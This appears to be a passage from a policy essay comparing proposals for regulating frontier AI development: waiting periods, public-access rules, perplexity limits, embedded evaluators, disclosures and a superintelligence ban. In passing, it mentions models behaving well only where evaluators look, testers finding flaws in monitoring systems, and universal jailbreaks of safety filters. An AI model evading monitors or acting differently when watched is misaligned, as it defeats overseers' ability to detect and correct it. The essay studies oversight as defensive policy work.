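A more detailed calculation also gives a short delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, the waiting period he proposes would add about four months. The forecasting model may be badly wrong,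 but the reason for the short delay is simple and probably right.

Even a waiting period that delays progress only a little can be useful, because it gives people time to study a model before it can affect its successor. Fourteen days would be a big improvement on the 24 hours Anthropic set aside for stress-testing Mythos Preview, if staff spent the time looking for faults.

A company could get around the rule in two ways. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might train a series of small upgrades, none of which counts as significant on its own. It could also label more of its work as safety research. Safety research and capabilities research overlap, since a model that follows instructions better over a long task is both safer and more useful. An evaluator who could read the company's records would be more likely to spot this than an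 official who saw only a quarterly summary.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals do. He compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Competition at home also limits what one company can achieve alone. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was slowing down. This competition is a good reason for a law that covers every developer, but it doesn't explain why the voluntary trial has to be as short as 14 days.

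### Patel's 90 days in public

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. Under his amendment, no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. A company wouldn't have to release every model it trained, and it could take as long as it liked to add safeguards before a release. The public version could also be more restricted than the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable, a version with more safeguards, had also been available to the public.

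A company might finish training a model on 1 January and need two months to prepare it for release. Amodei's rule, with a 90-day wait, would let the model start work on its successor on 1 April, even if nobody outside the company had seen it. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days would begin with the release on 1 March and end on 30 May.

The amendment would therefore close the gap between the public's models and the ones that do AI research, but not necessarily the gap between the public's models and the best one in existence. A company could still keep a stronger model for internal use in mathematics or in finding software flaws, as long as that model didn't contribute to the next one.

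The rule could also pressure a company into releasing a dangerous model. In the example, every extra week of work on filters would delay the company's research by a week, while a rival might already be past its 90 days. Patel replies that a dangerous model shouldn't build its successor either. But if the model is honest and merely easy for strangers to jailbreak, the company would have to choose between releasing it too early and giving up a fairly safe research tool. Amodei's second principle would reduce the pressure, because regulators could block a rushed release.

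Requiring an American company to release a model three months before using it for research would also help its rivals. A Chinese developer could begin distilling the model on the day of its release. If public models refused to do frontier AI research, as Patel suggests, rivals couldn't use them directly as researchers but could still distil their coding skill. The refusals would also prevent outsiders from testing how the model behaves when it does that research, which is the work the rule is about. Evaluators inside the company would have to run those tests on the unrestricted version.

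The effect of a rule that helps competitors catch up depends on who they are. If there is only one frontier developer, the rule would spread power more widely, which is one of Patel's aims. But if the competitors are careless or work for a hostile government, it could make loss of control or misuse more likely. American law also couldn't make Chinese companies wait.

A law based on the amendment would need to set minimum terms of access. Otherwise, a company could charge $10,000 a question and still claim that its model was publicly available.

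### Common limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that developers agree not to take models past certain levels of ability until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. They would measure ability partly by perplexity. The limit would apply whether or not a company planned to release its model.

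Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The log-perplexity, L, is the average loss over a large amount of text the model hasn't trained on, and the perplexity is e^L.

For example, if a model gives the correct token a probability of 80% once and 20% the next time, its losses are 0.22 and 1.61. The average is 0.92, so its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between two and a half equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

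OpenAI published scores for its own models, and Microsoft later published a score for one of its own. The perplexities below assume that the companies use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
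| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences in score look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities have repeatedly appeared as the score fell. He thinks AI could rapidly improve pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than people can improve alignment and monitoring. A shared limit would require companies to stop at an agreed score until they reached a particular safety milestone. He gives the example of developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's step-by-step reasoning.

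A perplexity limit would detect improvements that a limit on computing power would miss, because better methods let companies train a stronger model with the same number of chips. Developers can also check the score during training, so they could stop a run before they had a finished model that someone might misuse or steal.

Pachocki admits several weaknesses. Companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which other companies can't normally see. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because OpenAI let it use the same test and the two companies divide text in the same way. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that minimum a tiny improvement could represent a big jump in ability.

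The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, but scored about the same. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A company that had reached the limit could stop pretraining and put all its effort into those methods. A limit therefore also needs tests of the finished model, and Pachocki does say that it should use other measurements.

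Some critics doubt OpenAI's perplexity score itself. The researcher Toby Ord thinks the shape of the company's curve may be partly an artefact of how it was measured. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. But Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and limit. Amodei also welcomed it as a step towards a common measure, though Anthropic prefers to test what models can do and hadn't published its own scores.

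The proposal is also incomplete. Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. He also didn't say who would verify that a company had met the safety milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

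Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI reports that their plan relies on standards companies would agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role. Companies could start sooner than Congress could pass a law, and Microsoft's score shows that at least one other company is willing to take part. But any company could leave the agreement when it became expensive. Rivals that agree to hold back might also break competition law, which wouldn't be a problem if a law set the limit.

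### How much do embedded evaluators see?

Most of these rules depend on someone checking what companies do, and embedded evaluators could do much of that checking. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit them, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. Diario TI reports that Anthropic also works with METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

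Zvi says the companies have not delivered the full access they promised. They have let evaluators in but found it costly and awkward while protecting their intellectual property. In METR's review of Anthropic, for example, Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the public report.

Outside testers have found problems even with partial access. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers were given non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters and found ways past them, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

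For a separate review, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It was the first comparison of the risks from internal deployment across several companies. Such access makes it harder for a company to falsely claim that its internal models are ordinary.

Companies object that evaluators could leak trade secrets, but bank examiners see confidential records without publishing them. They also report to an authority that can act. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill is in a weaker position, because the company can narrow access after a critical report. A legal right of access would remove that threat. Evaluators would also need the right to publish their overall conclusions, or the public would know little more than before.

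A few evaluators inside a company that runs thousands of agents can only check a sample of its records, and a capable model might behave well wherever it expects them to look. Evaluators also can't stop a project themselves, so their warnings are useful only if a regulator or the company's leaders respond.

### What would companies have to disclose?

Charnock and colleagues' proposal from April 2026 is more modest. They want companies to report on their internally deployed models every 90 days, or sooner if the use of those models changes significantly. The reports would cover four subjects:

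| Subject | Example of a question | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in important fields? | Rivals may work faster if they learn of a big lead |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | The answer may reveal the company's methods |
| Safeguards | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Attackers may learn where the weaknesses are |
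| Governance | How many employees can use the model, and how senior are they? | Companies may avoid looking for faults they would have to report |

The proposed answer to most of the objections is for companies to publish a summary and give the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. That should work quite well for objections about trade secrets and security, but it won't help much if a company would rather not discover its own faults.

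The question about human review is especially useful because the answer would show how closely people supervise changes to the training process. The figure would need explanation, though. If experts review 95% of the changes, the other 5% could be trivial corrections or the most important changes.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record and could be used against them later. This seems too optimistic for a company in a close race, which might gain far more from a few months of uninterrupted research than it would lose from an embarrassing correction. Regular reports would work much better if evaluators could compare them with the company's records.

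### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the country had comprehensive federal rules, according to Common Dreams. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, and argues that the driver should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

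Unlike a rule about release, a ban on building superintelligence would cover models that are never released. It would also avoid the weakness Westover and Sheffield see in case-by-case approval, because regulators wouldn't have to decide which superintelligent models were safe. A pause would stop progress from speeding up dramatically, which Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI says nothing in Amodei's proposals would do.

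A ban on AI that surpasses human abilities would require regulators to decide what counts as surpassing them. A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would be better than people at some kinds of mathematics, but it might be worse at running a long project. If the ban covered AI that was better than people at any task, it would outlaw useful tools that nobody considers superintelligent. If it covered only AI that was better at everything, a company could build an extremely dangerous model and avoid the ban by showing that the model did one task badly.

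Amodei's main objection is that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Zvi replies that the United States has a larger lead than Amodei assumes and has other ways to slow China down, such as controls on chip exports. Both could make a temporary pause less risky. A permanent ban in one country is harder to defend on these grounds, because any lead would eventually run out. Such a ban would need an agreement with China and some way to detect secret training.

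Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI and could veto the bill.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Other critics think Amodei's plan goes too far, or suspect his motives. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers favour firms that can afford large legal teams, and that the incumbents would write those rules and then shut out everyone else. The Patriot Post, a conservative site, also asks who would benefit most from the rules in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026).

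Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of this complaint. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would have no new duties. But the exemption wouldn't help a challenger that reached the frontier, which is the company an incumbent would want to stop. Suppose the rules cost each frontier developer $100 million a year. Anthropic earned that much in about half a day in the third quarter of 2026, but it would be a fifth of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million. Lower fees for new companies, or publicly funded tests, would reduce the disadvantage without weakening the rules.

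The waiting period could reduce the leader's advantage. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's trial does, the leader would have to wait but a follower catching up would not. A perplexity limit shared by all companies would also hold back the leader first and give others time to close the gap. These rules would be an odd choice for companies that wanted to entrench themselves, unless they expected to write the exceptions.

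Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is a reasonable worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which a federal court found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. An official who could block a model's internal use could stop a company's research altogether. A law could limit the danger by requiring officials to give written reasons and meet deadlines, and by letting companies appeal quickly to a court. Regulators couldn't publish all their reasons, though, since some would describe how to misuse the model.

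### Which danger do the proposals cover least?

The table assumes that governments or companies carry out each proposal properly. "Misuse" includes misuse by a company's own staff.

| Proposal | Misuse | Loss of control | Lack of outside knowledge | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and tests, with power to block | Good protection against customers, less against insiders | Helps when tests reveal the danger | Regulators learn a lot, the public less | Little effect on companies, and more power for officials |
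| Embedded evaluators | May notice insiders | Can find weak monitoring | Large improvement if they can publish | May notice a secret plot |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Little effect | Some time to study each model | Little effect alone | May shorten a lead slightly |
| Patel's 90 days in public | Could increase misuse by customers | Public use exposes some faults | Large improvement | Rivals and the public get a version of the model |
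| Limits based on perplexity | Delays new dangerous abilities | Could help a lot, once someone sets a limit | Adds one comparable score | Lets followers catch up at the limit |
| Disclosures every 90 days | Show who has access | Show how closely people supervise | Large improvement if someone checks | Show who has access |
| Ban on superintelligence | No effect on existing models | Strongest protection, if enforceable | Little effect | Prevents a monopoly of superintelligence, but not of weaker AI |

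Of the risks, the proposals cover concentration of power the least. Several would reduce it as a side effect, Patel's the most, but none limits how far ahead one company may get or who inside that company may direct its best model. Amodei's five principles regulate models, and a sole frontier developer could comply with all of them. Its leaders would still decide who else could use the most capable AI in the world, even if the company passed every test, admitted evaluators and waited 90 days before each round of research.
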